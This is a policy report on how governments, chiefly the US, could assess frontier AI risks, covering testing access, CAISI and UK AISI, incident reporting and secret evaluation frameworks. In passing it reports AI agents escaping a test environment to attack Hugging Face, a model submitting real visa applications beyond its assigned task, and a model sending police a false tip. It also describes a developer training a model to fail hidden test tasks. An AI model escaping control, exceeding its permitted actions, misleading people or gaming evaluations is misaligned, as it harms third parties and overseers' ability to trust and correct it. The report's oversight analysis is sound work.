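No single organisation has all the information needed for a risk estimate. Alder, the developer in the earlier examples, knows how its model Heron behaves but not which criminal gangs are planning attacks. An intelligence agency may know about the gangs, but it can't tell how much Heron would help them unless someone tests the model. A government that wants its own estimate has to combine both kinds of information and employ people who can judge whether each is accurate.

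### Access to models, including unreleased ones

Before Heron's release, testers need a version without safeguards to measure what it can do, and the customer version to measure how often the safeguards stop someone from misusing it. If they get only the customer version and Heron refuses a question, they can't tell whether it could have answered well without the safeguards. They need to know this because someone could get around the safeguards by finding a jailbreak or stealing the model.

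Testers can run most tests by sending Heron questions or tasks and studying what it does. They need the model's parameters for some tests, such as those that measure what Heron can do after further training.

Testing shortly before a public release can also be too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks without human help) broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Officials will miss such dangers if they learn about a model only when its developer plans to sell it. They would need to know which models a company is training or using internally, what computer systems those models can reach, and who is monitoring them.

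### Specialists and secure computers

To assess these risks itself, a government would need people who know both AI and a relevant security field. A virologist who has rarely used AI may give up on a model after a few poor answers, and an AI engineer may not notice that a fluent answer leaves out a step essential to the experiment. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* (June 2026) describes people with both kinds of knowledge as extremely scarce. Horizon had an interest in stressing the shortage, because it was launching a fellowship to place such people in government.

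The work also takes time. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that testers have to examine every step an agent took, because a correct final result can hide a serious mistake.

Government testers would need little computing power compared with AI developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips for a government testing cluster. Meta used 16,000 to train one version of Llama 3.1, so even the larger cluster would be about 3% of that size.

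Security is the harder part. If Alder copies Heron's parameters to a government building, foreign spies have a second place to steal them from. The same computers might also hold secret test questions about nuclear weapons. The Federation's memo therefore proposes a facility with no connection to outside networks, designed to withstand attacks by foreign states. The memo argues that without one, the government could not safely host the most capable models and would have to skip some tests.

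### Intelligence, laboratory trials and incident records

No test of Heron can measure how many people might attack or how likely each is to try, but intelligence agencies and police can at least narrow the estimates. They can also find out which models attackers use, as the FBI did with ARTEX. Developers have evidence that these agencies lack. Alder can see that an account keeps asking about a particular toxin, but it may not be able to tell whether the user is a student or a foreign weapons scientist.

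Laboratory trials take too long to inform a decision on whether Heron should launch next month. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks in the 2025 trial of novices, and a more conclusive trial would need several times as many people.

Officials could use laboratory trials to interpret written tests, which are faster. If they gave every new model the same written test and ran a trial once a year, they could gradually learn how much an extra ten points on the test matters in a laboratory. They would have to keep the space, the staff and an approved procedure ready, because the model would be out of date by the time they had organised a trial from scratch.

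Records of real incidents can correct both kinds of test, especially if they include near-misses. Suppose AI agents have 100 near-misses a year, each with a 2% chance of becoming a serious incident (the numbers are invented). There would be two serious incidents a year on average, but none in about 13% of years (0.98¹⁰⁰). After a year with none, a government that recorded only serious incidents might conclude that the problem had gone away, while one that also recorded near-misses would see that they were still happening.

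All this requires a steady budget, because a single grant would pay for a benchmark that soon stopped being useful. Running a test can be cheap. At the median cost, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts at UK AISI's Zero Energy range come to about $2,000. But even tests that take months to build quickly become too easy for models, so most of the money has to go on staff who keep making harder ones.

### CAISI and UK AISI compared

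The United States gives CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. That implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and UK AISI's at nearly $90 million, a ratio of about one to six. Assuming a specialist costs $250,000 a year, including equipment and office space, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing or laboratory trials.

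CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. In April 2026 its director left within days of being hired, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of safety from 2024, left that post in 2026 but is still an adviser. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). When so few people have the right experience, a government may struggle to find advisers without ties to a developer.

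UK AISI, part of the British technology ministry, started with £100 million. It has used its budget, which is larger than CAISI's, to build its own simulated networks, and it publishes detailed results, including what went wrong in its tests. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, but it does more technical work than its public output suggests. In June, for example, it helped test Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5. The Federation of American Scientists credited CAISI in 2025 with consistently rigorous evaluations despite its small budget.

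Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model. Britain has less leverage because few developers are based there. Delo cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 59 notable models from American developers in 2025 and one from a British developer. CAISI can also draw on other agencies, such as the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories, which pay for some of their own work on AI. Comparing the institutes' budgets therefore exaggerates the difference between the two governments, though the institutes themselves are unequal.

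### Who does what in Washington?

CAISI works with those agencies through a taskforce it chairs, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it inherited from the old AI Safety Institute. NIST also lists the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security among the founding members. The members share specialists and equipment, design tests, and assess risks together. Besides weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, they study critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

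TRAINS is a way for agencies to work together, and its founding announcement gives it no power over a model's release. The formal duties come mainly from Executive Order 14409 and from a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that the White House issued in the same week. Horizon describes how the two documents divide the work:

| Department or agency | Main duties | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Decides which models are covered; helps build the cyber benchmark; helps willing developers protect their models | Benchmark covers only cyber |
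| Treasury | Leads the clearinghouse for software flaws; helps lead the benchmark and voluntary framework | Little role in AI policy before Mythos Preview |
| Homeland Security, through CISA | Directs the defence of civilian federal systems; helps operators of infrastructure; helps lead the benchmark | Lost about a third of its staff in a year; on its third acting director in June |
| Energy | Provides high-security computing and a range for testing AI in national security work | No task in the executive order |
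| Commerce | CAISI tests models by agreement; another bureau controls exports | NIST only advises on the benchmark; no task in the memorandum |

This arrangement suits cybersecurity fairly well because the NSA has many of the government's best hackers and the Treasury knows the banks that attackers would target. It suits biology much less because the order assigns no role to the Energy Department's laboratories, which have specialists in every kind of weapon of mass destruction and can run secret tests. Kratsios suggested in mid-2025 that Energy, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies could test for biological, chemical and nuclear risks.

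OpenAI and others in the industry want a civilian agency to do the testing. Developers might be more willing to show a model to an agency that doesn't break into foreign networks, but a civilian agency without secure computers or intelligence would miss part of the risk. Letting CAISI lead and borrow those resources through TRAINS is a reasonable compromise, if CAISI has enough staff to understand what it borrows.

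### Proposals for more capacity

#### An enlarged CAISI

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a much larger institute, "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and another $67–155 million a year to run, for a five-year total of about $490 million to $1.05 billion. The British institute's budget is roughly $80 million, near the lower end of the proposed yearly range, so the proposal is less extravagant than it looks when compared only with CAISI's $10 million.

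CAISI+ would test models and fund research on how to control them. Its director would also be the President's principal adviser on AI risks and could call emergency meetings of senior national security officials. In June 2026, such a director could have told the White House how much the jailbreak of Fable 5 added to attackers' abilities.

This proposal supplies more of the missing inputs than the others, but it is slow. The memo estimated that reaching full capacity would take more than 18 months, and recommended starting immediately so that CAISI+ would be ready by early 2027. If Congress funded it in early 2027 instead, it would not be ready until the second half of 2028. The memo also suggested sharing some costs with technology companies. If those companies made the models CAISI+ tests, this would weaken the case for a government institute.

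#### Sharing information and an AI threat fusion centre

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* in November 2025. One of its recommendations is that the government and the AI industry share more information, according to *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026). This would be cheaper than a new institute and could start sooner, but sharing alone doesn't let officials check what a company tells them.

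Rebecca Hersman, who used to direct the Defense Department's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, proposes a permanent AI threat fusion centre where intelligence officers would work with company staff who have security clearances. The government would tell developers which weapons its adversaries are pursuing, so that developers could design better filters. Developers would report suspicious requests and worrying test results. The centre would also run its own secret tests and judge whether publishing certain scientific data would help an attacker.

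Hersman would start with biology, because people in cybersecurity already have ways to share warnings. She thinks the Fable suspension turned into a "pickup game" because the government and Anthropic had no common set of facts.

Security clearances are a practical obstacle because they take a long time to get and AI companies employ many foreign nationals. A company can also break export control law by passing on details that would help someone make a weapon, even if it is trying to warn the government, so staying silent may be legally safer. Antitrust law may also restrict competing companies from pooling information.

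The rules that would persuade companies to take part could also make the centre less useful. Hersman wants to bar officials from using shared data for punitive regulation or law enforcement, and to exclude logs that identify users. If Alder reported that somebody seemed to be planning an attack, investigators would need an exception to both rules. Hersman would also let companies help run the centre. This makes sense for exchanging warnings, but developers should have no say in the government's final estimate of the risk from their own models.

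#### An incident regime

Ortega wants Congress to require developers to report incidents, under rules modelled on those for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. A government agency could then coordinate an emergency response, examine the model and the developer's documents, and order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. After an air accident, regulators can make every airline inspect a faulty part, but no American agency can currently do the equivalent for AI.

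The comparison with aviation is less exact for finding causes. Air crash investigators can often recover a broken part and test it. Ortega acknowledges that no existing tool can reliably explain why a model produced a particular output, so AI investigators would have to rely on records and attempts to reproduce the behaviour.

The 2025 proposal covers only models that are already public, so it could leave out many of the 2026 incidents, which happened while companies were testing their models. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, GovAI, a research organisation where Hersman works, extends the idea to training, testing and internal use. Its version would also include near-misses, require independent investigations of serious cases, and specify which records developers must keep.

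The four proposals are largely compatible, since a fusion centre would supply intelligence, an incident regime would supply records, and CAISI+ could analyse both. Incident reporting is probably the best place to start, because developers already have much of the information and the government wouldn't have to build a laboratory to receive it. But CAISI would soon need more staff to read the reports.

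### What needs a new law?

An agency can arrange a limited version of almost everything it needs to assess these risks through voluntary agreements. It needs Congress mainly for the power to compel cooperation, legal protection and large sums of money.

| Input | Possible without new legislation | Probably needs Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Voluntary agreements | A general duty to provide access |
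| Information on internal models | Voluntary disclosure | A duty to disclose |
| Specialists | Secondments and existing special hiring powers | Money for a much larger staff |
| Secure computing | Time on Energy Department computers | Money for a new facility |
| Intelligence | Briefings for people with clearances | Some relief from export control law |
| Laboratory trials | Studies within existing research budgets | A lasting programme of large trials |
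| Incident records | Voluntary reports | Compulsory reports, subpoenas and protection from lawsuits |
| Repeated testing | Moving money from other programmes | A reliable yearly budget |

Some of these boundaries are uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists thinks CAISI may be able to do its core work under existing law, and wants the White House to examine whether emergency statutes such as the Defense Production Act could provide further powers. These statutes might help in a crisis, but a developer could challenge their use in court, as one could have challenged the export controls on Fable.

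Voluntary arrangements are most likely to fail when the government most needs them. Alder has little reason to refuse a routine test, but it might well refuse one that could delay an important launch. Legal power isn't enough either. China's government has extensive authority over technology companies, but Delo notes that many leading specialists work in private research institutes that can't demand access to the companies' best models.

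The Trump administration is wary of legislation. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer and vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, wants to reassure the public by publishing a list of the laws that already apply to AI developers. He said in November that otherwise "535 legislators" might write a regulation that could kill the industry, according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

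### Where does incident reporting stand?

Delo wrote in November 2026 that no federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents. The state laws and the EU's code require it, but they have gaps. GovAI notes that California officials decided the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI did notify European authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with competitors.

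In October the Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and assigned Michael to design a reporting process. The Force is not a regulator, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not disclose an incident.

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the central term, "control incident", as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromises the limits or human oversight its operator imposed. The agencies also define near-misses and provide ways to report them.

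One recent case seems to fit the definition. Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The department processed none of them.

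If an attacker had tricked the model into doing this, it would not have been a control incident under the new definition. Officials would therefore learn a lot about loss of control from such reports, but little about criminals who misuse AI. Michael's process is meant to include hacks and jailbreaks as well.

Reporting deadlines can shorten only the delay after a company discovers an incident. In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery could have saved only a few days. To discover incidents sooner, companies have to monitor their models better, and the October guidance asks them to keep logs that are hard to tamper with.

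Companies also worry that an honest report could be used against them. Hoefer points out that an account of what failed and what engineers knew would help prevent the next incident but would also help someone suing the company. GovAI suggests testing legal protection for developers that report early and candidly. A sensible version would limit the use of the report itself in court but leave the company liable for the harm, so victims could still prove their case with other evidence.

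When the Super Intelligence Force met on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting AI safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also discussed how to let banks, energy companies and other operators of critical infrastructure report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies that signed the White House Accord agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The Accord sets no deadline for reporting incidents to the government.

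Victims of cyberattacks may face reporting requirements before AI developers do. Under a 2022 law, many operators of critical infrastructure will have to tell CISA about a substantial attack within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA published a draft rule in 2024, but the final version was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. The reports could give officials a better count of attacks to compare with their forecasts, even when nobody knows whether the attackers used AI.

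An older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies from some lawsuits when they voluntarily share information about cyber threats. It also allows defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. The law has lapsed twice, including during the 2025 government shutdown, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Congress revived it and passed another short extension in September 2026, so it was in force in late November but due to expire again on 11 December.

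The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the cyber information-sharing law to 2035, and 35 business associations support the extension, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech. Even a long renewal would not cover a developer's warning that its model can help someone make a pathogen, because the law protects only the sharing of information about cyber threats.

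## Can a secret or politically supervised assessment be credible?

An assessment is accurate if its estimates match the real danger. It is credible if the people who have to act on it have good reason to believe it. Officials might correctly conclude that Alder's model Heron could shut down a regional power grid, but power companies may not pay for new defences if they suspect the warning was a favour to one of Alder's rivals. Officials might also wrongly conclude that Heron is harmless, and people who believe them won't prepare for an attack.

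On 3 December 2026 the White House said AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", CNA reported. This government assessment may well be right, but the statement, as CNA reported it, didn't name the agency that made the assessment, describe its evidence or give its level of confidence. A bank deciding whether to replace its encryption software therefore had to take the White House's conclusion on trust.

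### Who needs to check what?

A power company doesn't need to know how the NSA's testers broke into a simulated network, but it does need to know which of its machines are at risk. Other audiences need different evidence:

| Audience | What it needs to check | What it had in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Whether the test measured their model properly and rivals face the same rules | A briefing for some large companies; test results "as appropriate" |
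| Congress | Whether testers' findings reached decision-makers unchanged, and which law authorises the process | No public CAISI reports since the spring |
| Operators of critical infrastructure | Which systems a model threatens, and how soon attackers could have it | Early access for trusted partners, but no public criteria for becoming one |
| Allied governments | Whether American methods are good enough to rely on | Some joint testing, but no published framework |
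| The public | Whether someone with no stake in the answer has checked it | News reports and companies' own statements |

Officials can answer many of Congress's questions in a closed hearing. This helps the public less, because people would have to trust legislators who can't repeat what they heard.

### How the American assessments became secret

CAISI used to publish some of its results, including an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse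 advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models for the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so rivalry between agencies may also have played a part.

The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research again "to the extent possible". His office published the letter on 30 June in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd supported the NSA's involvement, but argued that open findings help other researchers and pointed out that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. This is a strong argument, because anyone can download and test those models, so withholding CAISI's results on them hides little from attackers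 and deprives businesses of a warning.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework for reviewing new models by their 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, while policymakers and American allies were still waiting to see the rules. The White House briefed leading AI companies on 4 August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, and that much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

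Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". If that is correct, the framework excludes open-weight models, whose release nobody can undo.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy protects the largest developers, because the White House had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of its briefings (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Semafor had noted in August that companies without a briefing would struggle to decide whether to take part. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

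#### The lawsuit over the framework

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to see the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the reviews (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Officials blacked out nearly all the substance of the first release, which was 132 pages long (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

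On 30 October the government refused to release any part of another 30 records, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of them. The list includes the framework itself, which is only seven pages long, and a seven-page draft executive order from May, the only record listed on the framework's legal authority. The other 28 records are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could use a model before its release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which came despite a September agreement between the two sides. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

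One of those reasons is an exemption for classified national security information. But in August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified and the framework itself was not. Officials may have classified it later, or may regard only some passages as classified, in which case it is hard to see why they couldn't release the rest.

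#### CAISI's new reporting line

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the story, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he and others told it to stop publishing.

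On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI still wasn't publishing its research. Neither story says that anyone changed a test result.

### What does secrecy protect?

Some test results are **information hazards**, true information whose publication would help someone do harm. A detailed account of how Heron broke into a water company's control system could serve as instructions for doing it again. Criminals could learn which model to use from even a simple ranking.

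Tests can also lose their value once developers know what is in them. In the earlier example, Heron completed 34 of 50 secret tasks, above the threshold of 30. If Alder had seen the tasks, it could have trained Heron to fail five of them. Heron would then have scored 29 and avoided the label while remaining just as useful to an attacker. Published tasks can accidentally get into a later model's training data and make that model look more capable than it is.

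Companies also have secrets to protect. The government says it compiled the lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that developers gave it. Publishing the partner lists would help a developer's competitors and could show foreign spies which companies to target for access to an unreleased model.

These are good reasons to hide the tasks, the answers, unpatched software flaws and perhaps the exact threshold and the partners' names, but much weaker reasons to hide how a developer applies for a review, how long the review takes or what qualifies a company as a trusted partner. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, a White House official said that even when things are unclassified, the administration will not necessarily "broadcast them to everyone". That remark states a policy without identifying any harm from publication.

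Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. UK AISI disclosed that a configuration mistake had made its Zero Energy network easier to attack, so readers could take it into account. A similar mistake in the NSA's benchmark might last for years. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public cannot examine the quality or relevance of the benchmarks.

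### Is it a problem if testers report to the White House?

Some people told the Associated Press that moving CAISI closer to the President could give it more prominence and perhaps more money, and it is short of both. The White House official quoted by The Information said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to AI decisions. In a crisis like the one over Fable 5 in June, testers with direct access to the White House might get their findings to the right people sooner.

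Many credible agencies report to a president, but credibility is at risk when the officials who receive a finding can also change it or withhold it from everyone else. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. It could also exaggerate a danger to punish a developer during a conflict like the one it had with Anthropic.

The mere possibility of interference makes an honest assessment less useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in five is dangerous, and that CAISI detects 90% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. If it clears a model, the chance that the model is dangerous after all is

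(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%.

Suppose political appointees suppress half of the alarming findings and announce that those models are safe. A dangerous model then gets clearance 55% of the time, and the chance that a cleared model is dangerous rises to 12%. A hospital that can't tell whether this is happening, and considers both possibilities equally likely, should estimate that chance at about 7.5%. That is three times the true risk if CAISI is honest.

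The CIA offers a recent example of the kind of interference that critics fear. In February 2026 its director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the agency to withdraw or substantially revise 19 intelligence reports after a review by a presidential advisory board. He said the reports were not independent of political considerations. Stabile (2026) argues in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* that the withdrawals were themselves political. He points to one report on women's role in white supremacist violence, whose main conclusions later events supported. He also cites former officials who found no sign of bias or poor work in the reports they read.

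Stabile could make this argument because the CIA had published redacted copies of three of the reports. If the White House asked CAISI to weaken an unpublished assessment of Heron, outsiders would have nothing to compare with the final version.

### A label that companies cannot contest

The main objection to the NSA's role is that the agency both sets the standard for covered frontier models and applies it, so no outside experts can catch its mistakes. Mingyan Liu makes this objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

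Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objects that developers can decline to join the early-access programme but "can't decline the label", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. He also objects that they can't see the benchmark or challenge the result.

The order attaches no duty to the label, so a mistaken label might lead to little more than some awkward conversations between Alder and officials. But the government might also use the label to justify export controls like those it imposed on Fable, and then an error could cost Alder most of its revenue for weeks. The case for an appeal would be much stronger if Congress made the framework compulsory.

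An appeal would correct only some mistakes, however, because Alder would have no reason to appeal if the NSA wrongly decided that Heron was below the threshold. To catch such errors, someone else would have to retest a sample of the models that the NSA had not labelled.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted to authorise war, American intelligence agencies completed a joint classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, written in about three weeks. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found only a small number of old chemical munitions and no active nuclear programme.

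Part of the nuclear case rested on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's main experts on centrifuges, thought the tubes probably had another purpose. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, and did not see a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a full nuclear weapons programme. The tubes turned out to be for ordinary rockets.

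The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on one defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence controlled access to him, so the American analysts could not question him themselves. He later admitted making the story up.

The classified estimate recorded the disagreement about the tubes and named the agencies that dissented. The version the government published a few days later left out the agencies' names and many of the analysts' caveats. Few members of Congress are thought to have read the full classified text before they voted, so the dissent had little influence.

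In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the evidence did not support most of the estimate's main judgements. It found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their conclusions, though some Democratic members thought this understated the pressure on analysts. Secret assessments can therefore be badly wrong even when no politician alters them, because analysts may share an assumption that nobody tests.

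Outside reviewers can ask how many independent sources support a claim and whether anyone has checked those sources. Recorded dissent helps readers see which claims are weakest, and later lets them see whose judgement was better. In an assessment of Heron, the NSA might conclude that the model is below the threshold while CAISI thinks the testers gave it too small a budget. A reader who knew about the disagreement could ask for a longer test before the launch. The dissent has to appear in the version that decision-makers read, which in 2002 was often the shorter one.

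### How could outsiders check a secret assessment?

#### Federally funded research centres

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess frontier models. These are non-profit institutions that do long-term work for the government. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience working with the agencies that the executive order put in charge of the benchmark. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.

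Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do for cloud computing services that outside assessors have examined. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. She acknowledges that an extra assessor would add time and expense but considers this manageable. Time could be the harder constraint if the centre had to finish within the 30 days of early access.

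This plan would have a second qualified reviewer check the NSA's work and would remove one source of commercial bias. But the Defense Department, which the NSA belongs to, would choose the centres and already sponsors some of them. The centres would therefore be more independent of Alder than of the NSA. Liu's two main recommendations also don't give developers a way to appeal or require the government to publish results. A centre could gain some independence by sending its findings to Congress and the NSA at the same time.

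#### Published methods and secret tasks

The government could publish how it tests models without publishing the tasks. It could state how many tasks there are, what kinds of systems they involve, how many attempts a model gets, how much computing it may use, and whether its safeguards are on. Outside experts could then notice, for example, that the limits on attempts or computing were too low to reveal what Heron could do. UK AISI already publishes much of this for its simulated networks.

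Readers would still have to trust that testers had followed the published method. Officials could give a congressional committee a sealed copy of the threshold before the test, to show that they hadn't moved it after seeing Heron's score. They could also publish old tasks once the best models had solved them all, because those tasks would no longer be useful as a test. Researchers could then judge the benchmark's quality, though only in retrospect.

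#### Several versions of one assessment

With tiered disclosure, the government writes one assessment and gives each audience as much of it as that audience can safely have. For Heron, it could provide:

- the public with the conclusion, its probability, the level of confidence and any disagreement between agencies
- operators of critical infrastructure with the types of equipment at risk and a date by which to protect them
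- Alder with Heron's scores and full records of what it did in the tests
- allied governments with the methods and results, under existing intelligence-sharing agreements
- the responsible congressional committees with everything, including earlier drafts.

Releasing a public version of a secret assessment avoids the choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing, but it creates the problem that arose in 2002, when the public version sounded more certain than the secret one. Someone with access to both versions, such as an agency's inspector general, should confirm that they give the same probability, confidence and dissent. Congress could check earlier drafts to see whether anyone softened a finding after it reached the White House. Testers might write more cautiously if they knew that legislators would read their drafts, but that is a smaller problem than undetected changes.

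Tiered disclosure can do little to help small developers if officials choose who belongs in each tier. Alder may learn how the process works while a start-up with a similar model does not, so the rules of the process belong in the public tier.

#### Auditors paid by companies

Under the White House Accord, an outside auditor checks the same controls as a company's internal team, and a board committee reviews both sets of reports, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The signatories aim to have that committee meet by 31 January 2027, CNA reported. An auditor hired at the end-of-year deadline would have only a month to produce a report for the committee.

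Auditors can see records and interview staff that government testers might never reach, and they don't need money from Congress. But a clean audit of Alder, like one under the Illinois law, would not show how much Heron helps a hacker. The company also chooses and pays the auditor and can replace it. According to the Associated Press, developers can limit what outside evaluators see and stop using them. Illinois doesn't allow an auditor's fee to depend on the result, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. A government could reduce this incentive by assigning auditors and paying them from a fee charged to all developers.

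Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role government testing has if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that CAISI could repeat a few of the evaluators' tests each year. An evaluator would be less likely to overlook a problem if CAISI might find it.

#### Developers' own reports

Alder will always know more about Heron than any outsider, and it can publish a report on launch day. A developer's reports are most believable when they describe something specific and embarrassing that others can check, as when Anthropic admitted that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. A general warning that a model is dangerous is weaker evidence, because it can also advertise how capable the model is.

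The main weakness of these reports is that developers can choose which results to include. If Alder runs 15 tests and publishes only the ten most reassuring results, its report can mislead readers even if every sentence is true. The EU's code partly addresses this by requiring developers to send the regulator randomly chosen samples of a model's answers. A government could go further and require Alder to list its tests in advance, report every result and let CAISI repeat a few of the tests. If CAISI's results were much more alarming than Alder's, officials would have reason to doubt the rest of the report.

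## Is a focus on cyber and biological risk too narrow?

A government could estimate the risks of cyberattack and biological weapons accurately, convince the public that its estimates are honest, and still be surprised by a danger it never tested for. It can't test for everything, so it has to decide which dangers deserve their own rules and specialists.

### The case for a short list

Specialists are scarce, and each risk a government adds to its list spreads them more thinly. The Next Web reported that when the European Commission gained enforcement powers over frontier models in August 2026, the unit using them had 36 people. An equal split among the four risks named in the EU's code would leave nine people per risk to supervise every major developer. The shortage is a weaker argument against rules that need different specialists. An employment regulator can investigate biased hiring software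 without needing a virologist from CAISI, although the two agencies may compete for funding.

A short list of risks is also easier to agree on. In *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* (Ball, 2026), Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy under President Trump, and Ben Buchanan, who did so under President Biden, argued that AI poses immediate risks to national security and that both parties could support clear steps against them. Policies that both parties support are more durable. Biden's broad executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months, while the testing of AI models for weapons and hacking risks that began under him continued under Trump.

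Republicans and Democrats also agree on some dangers beyond cyber and biological risk. The Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) rates bipartisan measures, such as children's online safety and chip export controls, as the most likely to become law in the next Congress. If bipartisan agreement determines which risks a targeted approach covers, there is a strong case for including harm to children.

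#### What would broader rules cost?

The Manhattan Institute points out that phones have used AI in their cameras and keyboards for years without trouble, and argues that more scrutiny of such products would impose "needless costs". In Townhall's *The Real AI Risk Isn't Regulation. It's Strategic Blindness*, Reynold Schweickhardt of the Foundation for American Innovation similarly argues that officials should review the few frontier systems that could threaten national security and leave alone the software that companies use to manage property, set prices or detect fraud. Neither estimates the costs.

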